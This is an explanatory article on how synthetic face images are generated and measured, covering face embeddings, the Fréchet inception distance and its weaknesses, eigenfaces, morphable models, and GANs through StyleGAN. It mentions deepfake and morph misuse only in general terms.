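# Synthetic Face Images: How They Are Generated and How They Are Misused

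## What is a synthetic face, and how is realism measured?

A synthetic face is a picture of a face that a computer model generated rather than one a camera recorded. It may show a person who doesn't exist, or a real person in a scene that never happened. Film studios were putting photorealistic computed faces on screen by 2003, but each one took a great deal of skilled labour. Since the late 2010s, neural networks, which are programs built by fitting millions of adjustable numbers to examples, have produced such faces in any quantity and at very little cost per picture. Film-makers and researchers use these pictures, as do people who forge identities or make sexual images of others without their consent.

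### Pictures as lists of numbers

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. A colour picture 1,024 pixels wide and 1,024 high is therefore a list of 1,024 × 1,024 × 3 = 3,145,728 numbers. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and treat it as a single point in a space of about 3.1 million dimensions. Almost every point in that space is an image that looks like television static. Photographs of faces fill a tiny part of the space, and they fill it unevenly, since smiles are common and eyepatches are rare. A probability distribution describes this unevenness by assigning more weight to the regions where photographs of faces are likely to lie and almost none to the static.

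Nobody can write that distribution down, but examples from it can be collected. A generative model is trained on examples to produce new samples that resemble them. It does this by approximating the distribution and drawing samples from the approximation. A new picture need not be a copy of a training photograph or a collage of several, although some models memorise individual training pictures and reproduce them.

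Most face generators start from a latent vector, a list of random numbers from which the generator computes an image. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) presented the face generator now known as StyleGAN, whose latent vector has 512 entries. (A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its output from real images.) Those 512 numbers determine the pose, identity and lighting of a picture with three million values, while separate random noise determines only details such as the position of individual hairs. Attributes such as age and hair length correspond to certain directions in the space of latent vectors rather than to single entries, and moving steadily from one vector to another gradually turns one face into the other.

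Karras and colleagues also averaged the latent vectors after a first transformation inside the network, and produced a kind of average face from the result. Moving other vectors towards that average generally improved image quality but reduced variety somewhat. Diffusion models start from random pixels or codes and remove noise in steps to make an image. The random start usually contains far more than 512 numbers but, as with latent vectors, it makes one output differ from the next.

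### Four outputs that share a name

The word "deepfake" came into use at the end of 2017 for videos with swapped faces, and many people now use it for any synthetic face. It covers at least four kinds, which differ in their inputs and in who can be harmed.

The simplest kind of synthetic face shows an invented person. The generator makes it from a random latent vector, without a photograph as input, and the face is not meant to match any real person.

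To get a new picture of a real person, the user also gives the model one or more photographs of that person. The model then generates every pixel of a new image showing them in another pose or place. Engineers call using photographs to steer the model this way "identity conditioning".

An edited or swapped face, by contrast, begins with an existing picture or video and alters part of it. *Deepfake Generation and Detection*, a 2024 survey by Pei, Zhang and colleagues, distinguishes several such operations. Face swapping replaces the identity of a target face with that of a source face but keeps the target's expression and skin tone. Attribute editing changes a trait such as age or expression and leaves the rest alone. Face reenactment transfers one person's movements to another person's picture, and talking-face generation fits the mouth to a given speech. In a swap, the body, the room and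 the light can all be genuine, which helps make the picture persuasive.

The last type is the face morph, an image blended from two people's faces so that a face recognition system matches it to both. It looks like an ordinary portrait of one person, and its main use is identity document fraud.

### Measuring whose face it is

These distinctions depend on identity, which is hard to judge from raw pixels. Two photographs of the same woman, one in sunlight and one indoors, can differ in nearly all of their three million pixel values. Face recognition networks therefore reduce each picture to a face embedding, a short vector computed so that embeddings of the same person lie close together. In the widely used method from *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), the embedding has 512 entries. StyleGAN's latent vector has the same length, but only by coincidence. The latent vector is the input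 a generator turns into a picture, while the embedding is the output a recognition network computes from a picture.

ArcFace is trained as a classifier. Each person in the training set has a centre, a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and the network must assign every photograph to the right centre. The score for a centre depends on the cosine of the angle θ between it and the photograph's embedding. For the correct person, however, Deng and colleagues compute the score from cos(θ + 0.5) instead of cos θ, as if the photograph were 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) further from the centre than it is. This lowers the correct person's score, and the network can compensate only by packing each person's photographs more tightly together. After training, the developers discard the centres and keep the network, which also works on people who were not in the training set.

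To compare two faces, the system takes the cosine similarity of their embeddings a and b:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Deng and colleagues measured the angles on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set of 13,233 photographs. With one version of their network, a photograph was on average 28.05 degrees from the centre of its own person's photographs. Each person's centre was on average 66.55 degrees from the nearest other person's centre. The cosines of these angles are about 0.88 and 0.40, and an identity check sets a threshold between such values. The gap narrows when pose or age differs between the photographs. A stronger version of the network judged 99.82% of pairs correctly on the standard set and 92.08% on a variant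 with large differences in pose.

In these terms, a good swap lies near the source person and away from the target, and a morph lies near enough to two people to pass the threshold for each. An invented face should lie far from everybody, though drawing a latent vector at random does not guarantee this. These distances do not measure whether an image looks like a photograph, since a crude likeness can match its subject well and a flawless portrait can match no one.

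### Why faces became the test case

Researchers needed a common subject to compare how realistic different generators' images were, and portraits suited them. Faces have the same parts in the same arrangement, and software can locate the eyes and mouth, then rotate, scale and crop each photograph so that these features sit in the same place. After this alignment, a given position in the vector holds roughly the same thing in every picture, such as a corner of the left eye, which makes the distribution easier to learn. Karras and colleagues had more trouble with cats, whose photographs vary widely in pose, zoom and background.

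Human viewers are the other reason. *How many faces do people know?* (Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton, 2018) estimates that people know about 5,000 faces on average, and viewers will probably notice a crooked tooth more readily than a crooked bedspread. But much of this skill is limited to familiar faces. *More than a sum of parts* describes an experiment in which people matched photographs to poor CCTV images. Those who knew the people shown were right about 90% of the time, while those who didn't did significantly worse on the same images. Because an invented person is unfamiliar to every viewer, viewers can rely only on their general sense of what faces look like, and only experiments on viewers can show whether that is enough.

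The usual dataset for training and testing is Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), which Karras and colleagues published with StyleGAN. It contains 70,000 photographs at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The researchers collected permissively licensed pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and aligned and cropped them automatically. Automatic filters removed some unsuitable pictures, and paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk then removed the occasional statue, painting or photograph of a photograph. FFHQ varies more in age, ethnicity, background and accessories than the earlier CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits. It also inherits Flickr's biases, as its makers acknowledged, and a photographer's permissive licence doesn't mean that the person pictured consented.

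### The Fréchet inception distance

If a generator is supposed to match a distribution, the natural test is to compare a set of real pictures with a set of generated ones. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proposed what became the standard score for this comparison, the Fréchet inception distance (FID).

1. Pass every real picture through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 object classes of a collection called ImageNet, and record the 2,048 numbers in its last pooling layer, just before the final classification.
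2. Compute the mean m₁ of these vectors and their covariance matrix C₁, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
3. Do the same for 50,000 generated pictures to obtain m₂ and C₂.
4. Treat both clouds of vectors as Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and compute

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2))

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better, and zero means that the means and covariances agree exactly.

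A case with one number per picture in place of 2,048 shows what the formula does. Suppose the real photographs average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and the generated ones average 12 with a standard deviation of 2. The covariance matrices shrink to the variances 9 and 4, and the score is

(10 − 12)² + 9 + 4 − 2√(9 × 4) = 4 + 13 − 12 = 5.

In one dimension, the formula is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations, here 4 + 1. The first term grows when the generated pictures differ from real ones on average, and the second grows when they vary less or more than real ones do.

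Heusel and colleagues tested FID on a large set of celebrity portraits. They blurred the pictures, added noise, covered parts with black rectangles, swirled them and replaced some with ImageNet photographs. FID rose with the severity of every disturbance, while an older measure, the Inception Score, sometimes stayed flat or moved the wrong way. Typical FID values on FFHQ include 8.04 for the generator that Karras and colleagues started from and 4.40 for their finished design.

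### What FID misses

FID cannot be calculated for a single portrait. To find which parts of one generated picture affected the score, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues had to add it to 49,999 others and trace its influence on the overall FID, in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022). The score therefore can't help someone who suspects that a particular profile picture is fake, and a generator with an excellent FID may still produce some badly malformed faces.

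A single score also combines different faults. In the one-dimensional example, a generator with the right mean of 10 but a standard deviation of 2 scores 1, and so does a generator with the right standard deviation of 3 but a mean of 11. The first produces too little variety and the second is off target, but a developer cannot tell from the score which fault is present. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *The Fault in Our Metrics*. They also show two visibly different sets of points, each arranged as a pentagon, whose distance is exactly zero because their means and covariances are the same. Chen (2026) demonstrated the same weakness with images in *What FID Hides*, starting from noise and adjusting 512 small images only to match the Inception means and covariances of real photographs. The results were still unrecognisable static, but they scored 24.7, compared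 with 58.6 for an equal number of real photographs held back for comparison. Ordinary generators are not designed to produce such a result, but it proves that images can have a low FID without containing any recognisable object.

FID has a more specific problem with faces. Its network, Inception-v3, was trained on ImageNet, which has no "person" or "face" class, so the training did little to make it sensitive to either. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that on FFHQ the score was most sensitive to regions outside the face, where objects such as seat belts, bow ties and graduation caps appear. They then selected pictures from one generator so that Inception-v3 assigned them to ImageNet classes in the same proportions as the real photographs. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, although the pictures themselves were unchanged. The same distance computed with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures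 with captions, fell only from 2.76 to 2.74. The 0.60 drop in FID is larger than the 0.40 improvement that Karras and colleagues got, at a higher resolution, from one of StyleGAN's main innovations, which is a reason to distrust small differences between published scores.

An FID score also depends on the reference images and on how many images are scored. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, stress that FID measures distance to a chosen set of real images and changes with the structure of that set, so scores on FFHQ and CelebA-HQ are not comparable. Vashist and colleagues scored real ImageNet photographs as if a generator had made them, and got 4.13 with 10,000 photographs and 0.85 with 50,000. Their experiment also implies that a generator that merely reproduced its training photographs would score very well, even though a face generator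 that did this would be presenting real people as invented ones.

FID is also calculated without human judges. For *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) paid more than 1,000 participants to judge whether pictures were real or fake, and collected 207,000 judgements. The pictures came from 41 generators trained on four datasets, including FFHQ. Neither FID nor any other existing score correlated strongly with how often participants mistook each generator's pictures for real ones. Diffusion models scored worse on FID than in human judgement, and Stein and colleagues traced much of the discrepancy to Inception-v3. Replacing it with DINOv2, a network trained on a large and varied collection of images without class labels, made the distance agree with the human results. Developers have been slow to make this change, and FID was still the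 most common way to rank image generators in 2026.

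## How were faces synthesised before neural networks?

Early statistical models represented a face as an average face plus a weighted sum of differences from it. In 1987, two mathematicians computed the mean and covariance matrix directly from the pixels of face photographs and used them to rebuild the faces. By 1999, this approach had progressed from small grey portraits to coloured 3D heads. The Fréchet inception distance, introduced in 2017, also uses a mean and covariance matrix to describe a set of pictures.

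### Eigenfaces

In *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces*, Sirovich and Kirby (1987) looked for a compact way to encode pictures of faces. They collected 115 pictures of students they stopped at random moments on campus at Brown University, almost all of them white men. Each picture had 128 × 128 = 16,384 grey pixels. They used a cross-hair on the monitor to line up the pupils and the middle of each face, and rescaled the brightness so that two patches of cheek matched a standard level.

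Their method was principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical technique that finds the directions in which a set of examples varies most.

1. Average the M pictures pixel by pixel to get the mean face Ψ, and subtract it from each picture Γₙ, which leaves the difference φₙ = Γₙ − Ψ.
2. Find the vector u₁ of length 1 for which the average of (u₁ · φₙ)² is largest. Find u₂ in the same way among the vectors at right angles to u₁, and continue. These vectors, the principal components, are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C = (1/M) Σ φₙφₙᵀ, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.
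3. Write a face as Γ ≈ Ψ + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_K u_K, where each weight is wₖ = uₖ · (Γ − Ψ).

Each component has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture, which looks like a ghostly grey face. Sirovich and Kirby called these eigenpictures. The usual name now, eigenfaces, comes from Turk and Pentland's *Eigenfaces for Recognition* (1991).

A face with three pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the pixels stand for forehead, cheek and chin, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and take four training faces:

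| Face | Forehead | Cheek | Chin | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 145 | 160 | 110 | 30 | 15 |
| B | 135 | 180 | 90 | 30 | −15 |
| C | 105 | 120 | 90 | −30 | 15 |
| D | 95 | 140 | 70 | −30 | −15 |
| Mean | 120 | 150 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The covariance matrix has the rows (425, 350, 250), (350, 500, 100) and (250, 100, 200). Multiplying it by u₁ = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) gives 900u₁, and multiplying it by u₂ = (1/3, −2/3, 2/3) gives 225u₂, so these are the first two components, with variances of 900 and 225. The first lightens the whole face, and the second lightens the forehead and chin but darkens the cheek. The remaining direction has zero variance, so two weights reproduce each training face exactly. The first weight alone accounts for 80% of the variance and reconstructs face A as (140, 170, 100), a fair likeness.

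To invent a face, draw the weights at random. Their standard deviations are √900 = 30 and √225 = 15, so w₁ = 12 and w₂ = −18 are unremarkable values, and they give

(120, 150, 90) + 12 × (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) − 18 × (1/3, −2/3, 2/3) = (122, 170, 82).

No one in the training set has this face. The procedure is a small generative model based on a Gaussian distribution, and the two weights are its latent vector.

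With real pictures the covariance matrix C has 16,384 × 16,384 entries, about 268 million, which Sirovich and Kirby considered too many for any computer then in prospect. They instead found its eigenvectors from a smaller matrix. With the differences φₙ as the columns of a matrix A, C = AAᵀ/M. If v is an eigenvector of AᵀA, with AᵀAv = μv, then multiplying both sides by A gives AAᵀ(Av) = μ(Av), so Av is an eigenvector of AAᵀ and therefore of C. For 115 pictures, AᵀA is only 115 × 115.

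Sirovich and Kirby reproduced a face to within 3% using about 40 weights, but only after cropping the pictures to the eyes and nose. When they tested three people from outside the collection with 40 weights, the error was 2.4% and 3.9% for two women, and 7.8% for a person photographed in deliberately poor light. Whole faces with hair needed more components, though they estimated that fewer than 100 would be enough.

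Neither pair of researchers was trying to create faces of people who don't exist. Turk and Pentland built a recognition system. Turk (2013) recalled in *Over Twenty Years of Eigenfaces* that the problem came from a television ratings company that wanted a set-top box to recognise who was watching and ignore the family dog. The system compared a viewer's weights with those of known people, and in many of their tests, 7 eigenfaces computed from 16 pictures were enough. To detect pictures that weren't faces, such as those of the dog, it measured how far a picture lay from "face space", the set of all pictures that the eigenfaces can produce. In the three-pixel example, the picture (80, 170, 130) has weights of zero, like the mean face, but it lies 60 units from face space and so is probably not a face.

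### Why adding pictures blurs them

Eigenfaces are better at compressing faces than at inventing them, because the method adds up whatever happens to occupy the same pixel. Consider a column of six pixels running down the lower half of a face, where the skin has brightness 200 and the line between the lips has brightness 40. One person's mouth is at the third pixel and another's at the fifth:

- first face: 200, 200, 40, 200, 200, 200
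- second face: 200, 200, 200, 200, 40, 200
- average: 200, 200, 120, 200, 120, 200

The average has two faint mouths instead of one dark mouth at the fourth pixel. Romdhani, Blanz and colleagues show this with photographs in *Morphable Models of Faces*, where averaging two portraits pixel by pixel gives a blurry picture with double contours. Lining up the eyes, as Sirovich and Kirby did, cannot prevent this because people's mouths, jaws and hairlines lie at different distances from their eyes. Turk also criticises the method because it is restricted to frontal views and cannot tell a change of identity from a change of pose, expression or lighting.

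### Active appearance models

The remedy is to average the positions of features separately from their brightness. In the example above, the mouth's mean position is the fourth pixel and its mean brightness is 40, which gives one sharp mouth. *Active Appearance Models* (Cootes, Edwards and Taylor, 1998) applied this idea to 400 face images, each with 122 labelled points around the main features, using PCA three times.

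The first analysis deals with shape. After aligning the sets of points, they put the coordinates from each image into a vector x and obtained

x = x̄ + P_s b_s

where x̄ is the mean shape, the columns of P_s are the components and b_s holds the weights, 23 of them in this case. For the second analysis they warped every image, triangle by triangle, until its points matched the mean shape. Each pixel then showed the same part of the face in every image. About 10,000 grey values from this patch, adjusted for overall brightness and contrast, formed a texture vector g with 114 weights:

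g = ḡ + P_g b_g

Shape and texture are correlated. A smile, for example, changes both the outline of the mouth and the shading of the cheeks. The third analysis therefore rescaled the shape weights, which measure distance, to make them comparable with the texture weights, which measure brightness, and combined the two sets. The result was a single list of 80 numbers that covered 98% of the variation in the training images. To synthesise a face, the program computes a shape and a texture from these numbers and warps the texture from the mean shape into the new one.

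"Active" refers to how the program fits the model to a new picture. Cootes and colleagues changed the parameters of known faces by known amounts and recorded how the synthesised face then differed from the image. From many such examples, they learned a linear rule that converts these differences into corrections to the parameters. The program applies the rule repeatedly until the match stops improving. In a later version of the work, published in 2001, they reported searches of less than a second on a 400 MHz PC. Of 2,700 searches started up to 10% of a face width from the correct position, 13% failed.

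However, the model is still flat. When a head turns, the nose hides part of one cheek and an ear comes into view, so some points vanish and others appear. A flat model can learn small turns, but only as one more pattern in its training images, and its main components mix pose with identity and expression.

### The 3D morphable model

In *A Morphable Model for the Synthesis of 3D Faces*, Blanz and Vetter (1999) modelled shape and texture separately, but used 3D scans instead of photographs. Pose and lighting could then be computed from geometry and physics, so the statistical model had to describe only the face. According to a related patent, *Method and apparatus for the processing of images*, the scans were of 200 young adults, 100 women and 100 men. The laser scanner recorded the surface's colour and its distance from a vertical axis at 512 heights and 512 angles.

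Two scans can be added only if the same entry in each refers to the same spot, such as the tip of the nose. Egger and colleagues (2019) treat this dense point-to-point correspondence as one of the two ideas that define a morphable model. Nobody could mark tens of thousands of points on 200 heads by hand, so Blanz and Vetter adapted optical flow, an algorithm for tracking motion between video frames. For each point on one scan, it looks for the nearby point on the other with the most similar depth and colour. It sometimes failed near the edges of the scans. Romdhani and colleagues later had an expert pick the good matches, built a model from those and used it to correct the rest.

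With the points matched, each head becomes a shape vector S, which lists the x, y and z coordinates of every point, and a texture vector T, which lists their red, green and blue values. PCA on each gives

S = S̄ + α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + …

T = T̄ + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + …

where S̄ and T̄ describe the average head, and sᵢ and tᵢ are the components. Two hundred heads yield at most 199 components for each equation. The patent describes a way to get more variety from them by dividing the face into eyes, nose, mouth and surroundings and blending each region separately.

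Extreme coefficients produce monsters. The model therefore assigns each shape a probability proportional to

exp(−½ Σ αᵢ²/σᵢ²)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of coefficient i among the scanned heads, and it treats texture in the same way. A head that is one standard deviation from the average on a single component is 0.61 times as probable as the average head. At four standard deviations the factor is 0.0003.

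### From one photograph to a head

Blanz and Vetter's most striking result was a 3D head computed from a single photograph. The program searches for the coefficients α and β, and for a set of rendering parameters ρ that describe the camera position, the size of the face and the light. A user supplies rough starting values for size, orientation and illumination. The program then renders the current head as a picture, subtracts it from the photograph and adds up the squared differences over all pixels, which gives an image error E_I. It adjusts all the parameters together to reduce

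E = E_I/σ_N² + Σ αᵢ²/σ_S,ᵢ² + Σ βᵢ²/σ_T,ᵢ² + (a penalty for unlikely values of ρ)

where σ_N is the expected noise in the photograph.

The penalties are necessary because many different heads could produce the same photograph. A dark patch on a cheek may be dark skin or a shadow, and a nose seen from the front could have many profiles. Among the heads that match the picture about equally well, the penalties favour the one closest to the average.

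At each step the program evaluates only a random selection of the small triangles that make up the surface. This saves time, and the randomness helps it escape poor solutions. It starts with a low-resolution copy of the picture and later refines the four regions separately. Finally, it removes the estimated effect of the light from the photograph and copies details that the model cannot express, such as blemishes, onto the head.

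The user can then turn the head, change the lighting, make the face heavier or make it smile, and render the result back into the original picture. The inventors did this with the *Mona Lisa*. Whatever the photograph didn't show, such as the far side of a turned face, is a statistical guess based on 200 young adults, so it can look plausible but be wrong about the person.

### Why the results did not pass for photographs

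Correspondence removes the double contours, but some details have no counterpart on other faces. One person's freckle corresponds to clear skin on everyone else, so the average dilutes it. PCA drops most of what remains because rare, small marks contribute little to the total variance, and the resulting skin is smooth. *SPHEAR* (2023), which introduces a newer head model, describes the skin texture of most earlier models as low-frequency, meaning it has broad changes of tone but no fine grain.

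Hair is harder to model. Cootes and colleagues noted that their method cannot handle structures with a varying number of branches, and strands of hair likewise have no one-to-one match from head to head. Blanz and Vetter's scanner couldn't capture hair adequately either, so the patent suggests adding a standard hairstyle or a hat. Scanning more people did not solve this. *The Liverpool-York Head Model*, from the University of York, draws on scans of more than 1,200 people, all wearing tight latex caps.

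The interior of the mouth is missing because a scan that records one distance for each height and angle describes only a single outer surface, with no place for teeth or a tongue behind the lips. The eyes become coloured patches on that surface, without a separate eyeball that can turn or a transparent cornea in front of the iris. In 2023, *SPHEAR* found that many models still lacked eyes, teeth, a tongue and hair, and researchers often filled the gaps with parts made by artists.

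### What survived

Turk wrote in 2013 that it was time to retire eigenfaces, even as a baseline for comparison, but the geometry behind them is still used. In a face space, the average face lies at the centre and distinctive faces lie further out, so multiplying all of a face's coefficients by a number above 1 produces a caricature, and reversing their signs produces an "anti-face". StyleGAN also has an average face at its centre, and psychologists have since studied whether averageness might help viewers spot generated faces.

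Blanz and Vetter asked users to rate example faces for traits such as gender or body weight. From the ratings, they computed a direction for each trait, meaning the shape and texture changes that alter it while affecting other traits as little as possible. Researchers at the University of York found a direction for age, much as one fits a line to data, and used it to make a head older or younger. Neural generators also have such directions, although they compute the picture with a nonlinear network instead of a weighted sum.

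Researchers still build 3D models. *3DCMM* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a morphable face model with a neural network that predicts the scalp, to create whole heads for avatars, headwear design and cranial diagnosis. A 3D model has separate controls for pose, expression and light, so developers use it to steer neural generators, whose latent vectors tend to mix these properties. They also render large numbers of 3D heads as training images for face recognition, since the identity in each image is already known.

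## How does a generative adversarial network produce a face?

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, an early neural counterpart to eigenfaces. An encoder network turns a photograph into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry of a latent vector, and the program draws the vector as z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard Gaussian. A decoder network then computes a picture from z. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the sum of two penalties, one for the difference between the decoder's picture and the original, and one for the difference between the encoder's distribution and a standard Gaussian. Because of the second penalty, a user can later leave out the encoder, draw z from a standard Gaussian and obtain a new face.

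These faces were blurred for much the same reason as averaged portraits. Several photographs can lead to the same z, and the decoder has to produce one image for all of them. If a pixel shows skin (brightness 200) in half of those photographs and dark hair (40) in the other half, a decoder that outputs 200 is right half the time and has a mean squared error of ½ × 160² = 12,800. A decoder that outputs 120, a grey found in none of the photographs, has an error of only 80² = 6,400. *Towards Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* (2017) traced the blur to this averaging. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the general rule that, under squared error, the best output is the mean of all the pictures that could have produced the code. Sharp faces required a penalty that is higher for a grey smear than for a crisp strand of hair a few pixels out of place.

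### Two networks with opposite objectives

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) replaced the fixed penalty with a second neural network. The generator G computes a picture G(z) from a random latent vector z. The discriminator D takes a picture x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the training photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. The discriminator can easily tell blurred generated pictures from sharp photographs, so training now penalizes the generator for blur.

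Both networks act on one quantity:

V(D, G) = E_real[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E_real means an average over training photographs, and E_z an average over random latent vectors. V is high when D gives photographs values near 1 and generated pictures values near 0. Training changes D to raise V and changes G to lower it, in alternation:

1. Draw a small batch of photographs and a batch of latent vectors, and compute a picture from each vector.
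2. Hold G fixed and change D's parameters slightly in the direction that raises V.
3. Draw new latent vectors, hold D fixed and change G's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers V.
4. Repeat, usually for millions of pictures.

Developers can update the discriminator several times for each update of the generator, but Goodfellow and colleagues updated it once, which required the least computation. The generator never takes a photograph as input and learns only from a gradient, a list of derivatives that gives, for every pixel of the generated image, how the discriminator's output would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. The chain rule of calculus carries these derivatives back through the generator to its parameters. When training ends, developers keep the generator and usually discard the discriminator.

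### What the best discriminator computes

For a fixed generator, the ideal discriminator has a simple formula. Write p_real(x) for the probability density of picture x among photographs and p_generated(x) for its density among generated pictures. The contribution of x to V is

p_real(x) log D(x) + p_generated(x) log(1 − D(x)).

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_real/D = p_generated/(1 − D), and therefore

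D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x)).

For example, a crude discriminator might respond only to glasses. If 20% of real faces and 5% of generated faces have them, its best output is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8 for a face with glasses and 0.80/(0.80 + 0.95) = 0.46 for a face without. The next update therefore makes the generator produce glasses more often. Once glasses are equally common in real and generated faces, the output is 0.5 with or without them, and the generator has no further reason to add more.

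Goodfellow and colleagues substituted D* into V and obtained −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. In theory, the generator therefore does best when its output exactly matches the distribution of photographs. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real networks satisfy neither condition. As *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, V is not convex in the generator's parameters or concave in the discriminator's, so the classical convergence guarantees do not apply. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged the gap between theory and practice and pointed to neural networks' good performance in practice.

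"Generative Adversarial Nets" reported modest results for faces. On the Toronto Face Database, the model scored 2,057 on an estimate of how probable the model made unseen faces, behind an older autoencoder's 2,110. The paper described this estimate as unreliable for data with many dimensions. It claimed only that its pictures were competitive with those of existing methods.

### One update with numbers

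A picture with a single pixel can illustrate the arithmetic. The pixel's brightness relative to mid-grey is x, and the photograph in the batch has x = 2. The generator is G(z) = z + g with g = −2, so z = 0 gives x = −2, which is far too dark. The discriminator is D(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−ax)) with a = 0, so it outputs 0.5 for every picture. Both networks take steps of 0.5 times the gradient.

For the discriminator, the derivative of V with respect to a is

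(1 − D(2)) × 2 − D(−2) × (−2) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2,

so a rises from 0 to 1. The output for the photograph is now 0.88 and the output for the generated picture is 0.12.

The next step updates the generator. The derivative of log(1 − D(G(z))) with respect to g is −a × D(−2) = −0.12, so a step that lowers this term raises g by only 0.06, from −2 to −1.94. The worse the generated pictures are, the closer D(G(z)) is to 0 and the smaller the correction. Goodfellow and colleagues recognised this problem and in practice trained the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead. The derivative of that term is a × (1 − D(−2)) = 0.88, so g rises by 0.44 to −1.56, over seven times as far. The discriminator outputs 0.17 for the new, lighter picture, and the next round begins.

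### Mode collapse

The alternation can fail if the discriminator stays fixed for too long, because the generator's best response is then to produce the one picture with the highest D for every latent vector. Researchers call this mode collapse, because the generator covers only one or a few of the peaks, or modes, of the real distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "the Helvetica scenario" and advised against training G too much without updating D. A later discriminator update will lower D for the repeated face, but the generator may then move to another single face, and this cycle can repeat.

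Karras, Aila and colleagues later saw the collapse happen within a dozen batches, typically after the discriminator had overshot and both networks' internal signals had begun to grow. A discriminator that examines pictures one at a time cannot directly detect the repetition, since each of sixteen identical portraits may be good on its own. In *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), they therefore gave the discriminator an additional number that measures how much the pictures in a batch differ from each other. This number is zero for sixteen identical portraits but not for sixteen different photographs.

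Partial collapse is harder to notice. A generator can produce many different faces but omit hats, children or unusual poses. Researchers can estimate this loss with recall, the share of training pictures that lie within the generator's range according to the features of a recognition network. On FFHQ, the original StyleGAN had a recall of 0.399 and StyleGAN2 reached 0.492, so by this measure both generators missed more than half of the variety in their training data.

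### From small pictures to a megapixel

The first GANs worked on small images and often failed on larger ones. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) presented a family of designs, known as DCGAN, that trained stably in most settings. Their networks consist mainly of convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across an image and apply the same weights everywhere, so the network need not learn an edge separately for each position. Their generator turns 100 random numbers into a small grid with many channels, then enlarges it to 64 × 64 pixels through four convolutional layers. The discriminator does the reverse, reducing a picture to one number. Radford and colleagues also rescaled the signals in most layers to a mean of zero and a variance of one across each batch, which was critical for preventing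 the generator from collapsing early in training and producing only a single picture.

For faces, Radford and colleagues searched the web for the names of 10,000 people and cropped about 350,000 faces from the 3 million images they found. The resulting portraits were small and often distorted, but the latent vectors had a useful structure. The average vector for three smiling women, minus that for neutral women, plus that for neutral men, produced images of smiling men. A "turn" vector, made from faces looking left and right, rotated other generated heads. Single examples gave unstable results, so the researchers averaged several.

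Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, combined a variational autoencoder with a generative adversarial network. They trained the autoencoder to match a photograph's features, as computed by the discriminator, instead of its raw pixels. The resulting faces looked better than those from a model trained on pixel errors. Arithmetic on the latent vectors could add glasses to a face here too.

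High resolution made the discriminator's task too easy, because fine detail offers many ways to tell generated pictures from real ones. When the two sets hardly overlap, the generator's gradient can point in a more or less random direction. Karras and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia avoided this by starting training with pictures of 4 × 4 pixels. They then doubled the resolution eight times, up to 1,024 × 1,024, adding layers to both networks each time. At 4 × 4 the network can learn little more than the colours of skin, hair and background. It learns to produce eyes, and later eyelashes, as layers are added.

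Each new layer faded in gradually. During the transition, the output was

(1 − α) × (enlarged picture from the old layers) + α × (picture from the new layers),

and α rose from 0 to 1 while the discriminator processed 800,000 photographs. The networks then trained for another 800,000 before the next doubling. The method also saved time, since most of the training took place on small pictures. A progressive run got through 6.4 million photographs in 96 hours, and Karras and colleagues estimated that an ordinary run would have needed about 520.

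Researchers trained Progressive GAN on CelebA-HQ for four days on eight graphics processors. It produced varied megapixel portraits, but users had little control over them. The latent vector entered only at the first layer, and nobody could predict which part of it would affect the hair and which the pose.

### Inside StyleGAN

StyleGAN, from 2018, kept the discriminator of Progressive GAN and redesigned the generator. The new generator begins with an eight-layer mapping network, which converts the random latent vector z into another vector w, also with 512 entries. This extra step is meant to handle combinations of traits that are rare in the training data. Suppose the photographs include short-haired men, short-haired women and long-haired women but hardly any long-haired men. Since z always comes from the same fixed distribution, which has no gap, the generator has to bend the relation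 between z and the face so that no region of z produces the missing combination. Moving in a straight line through z may then change several traits at once. The distribution of w can take any shape, including one with gaps, so traits can lie along straighter directions.

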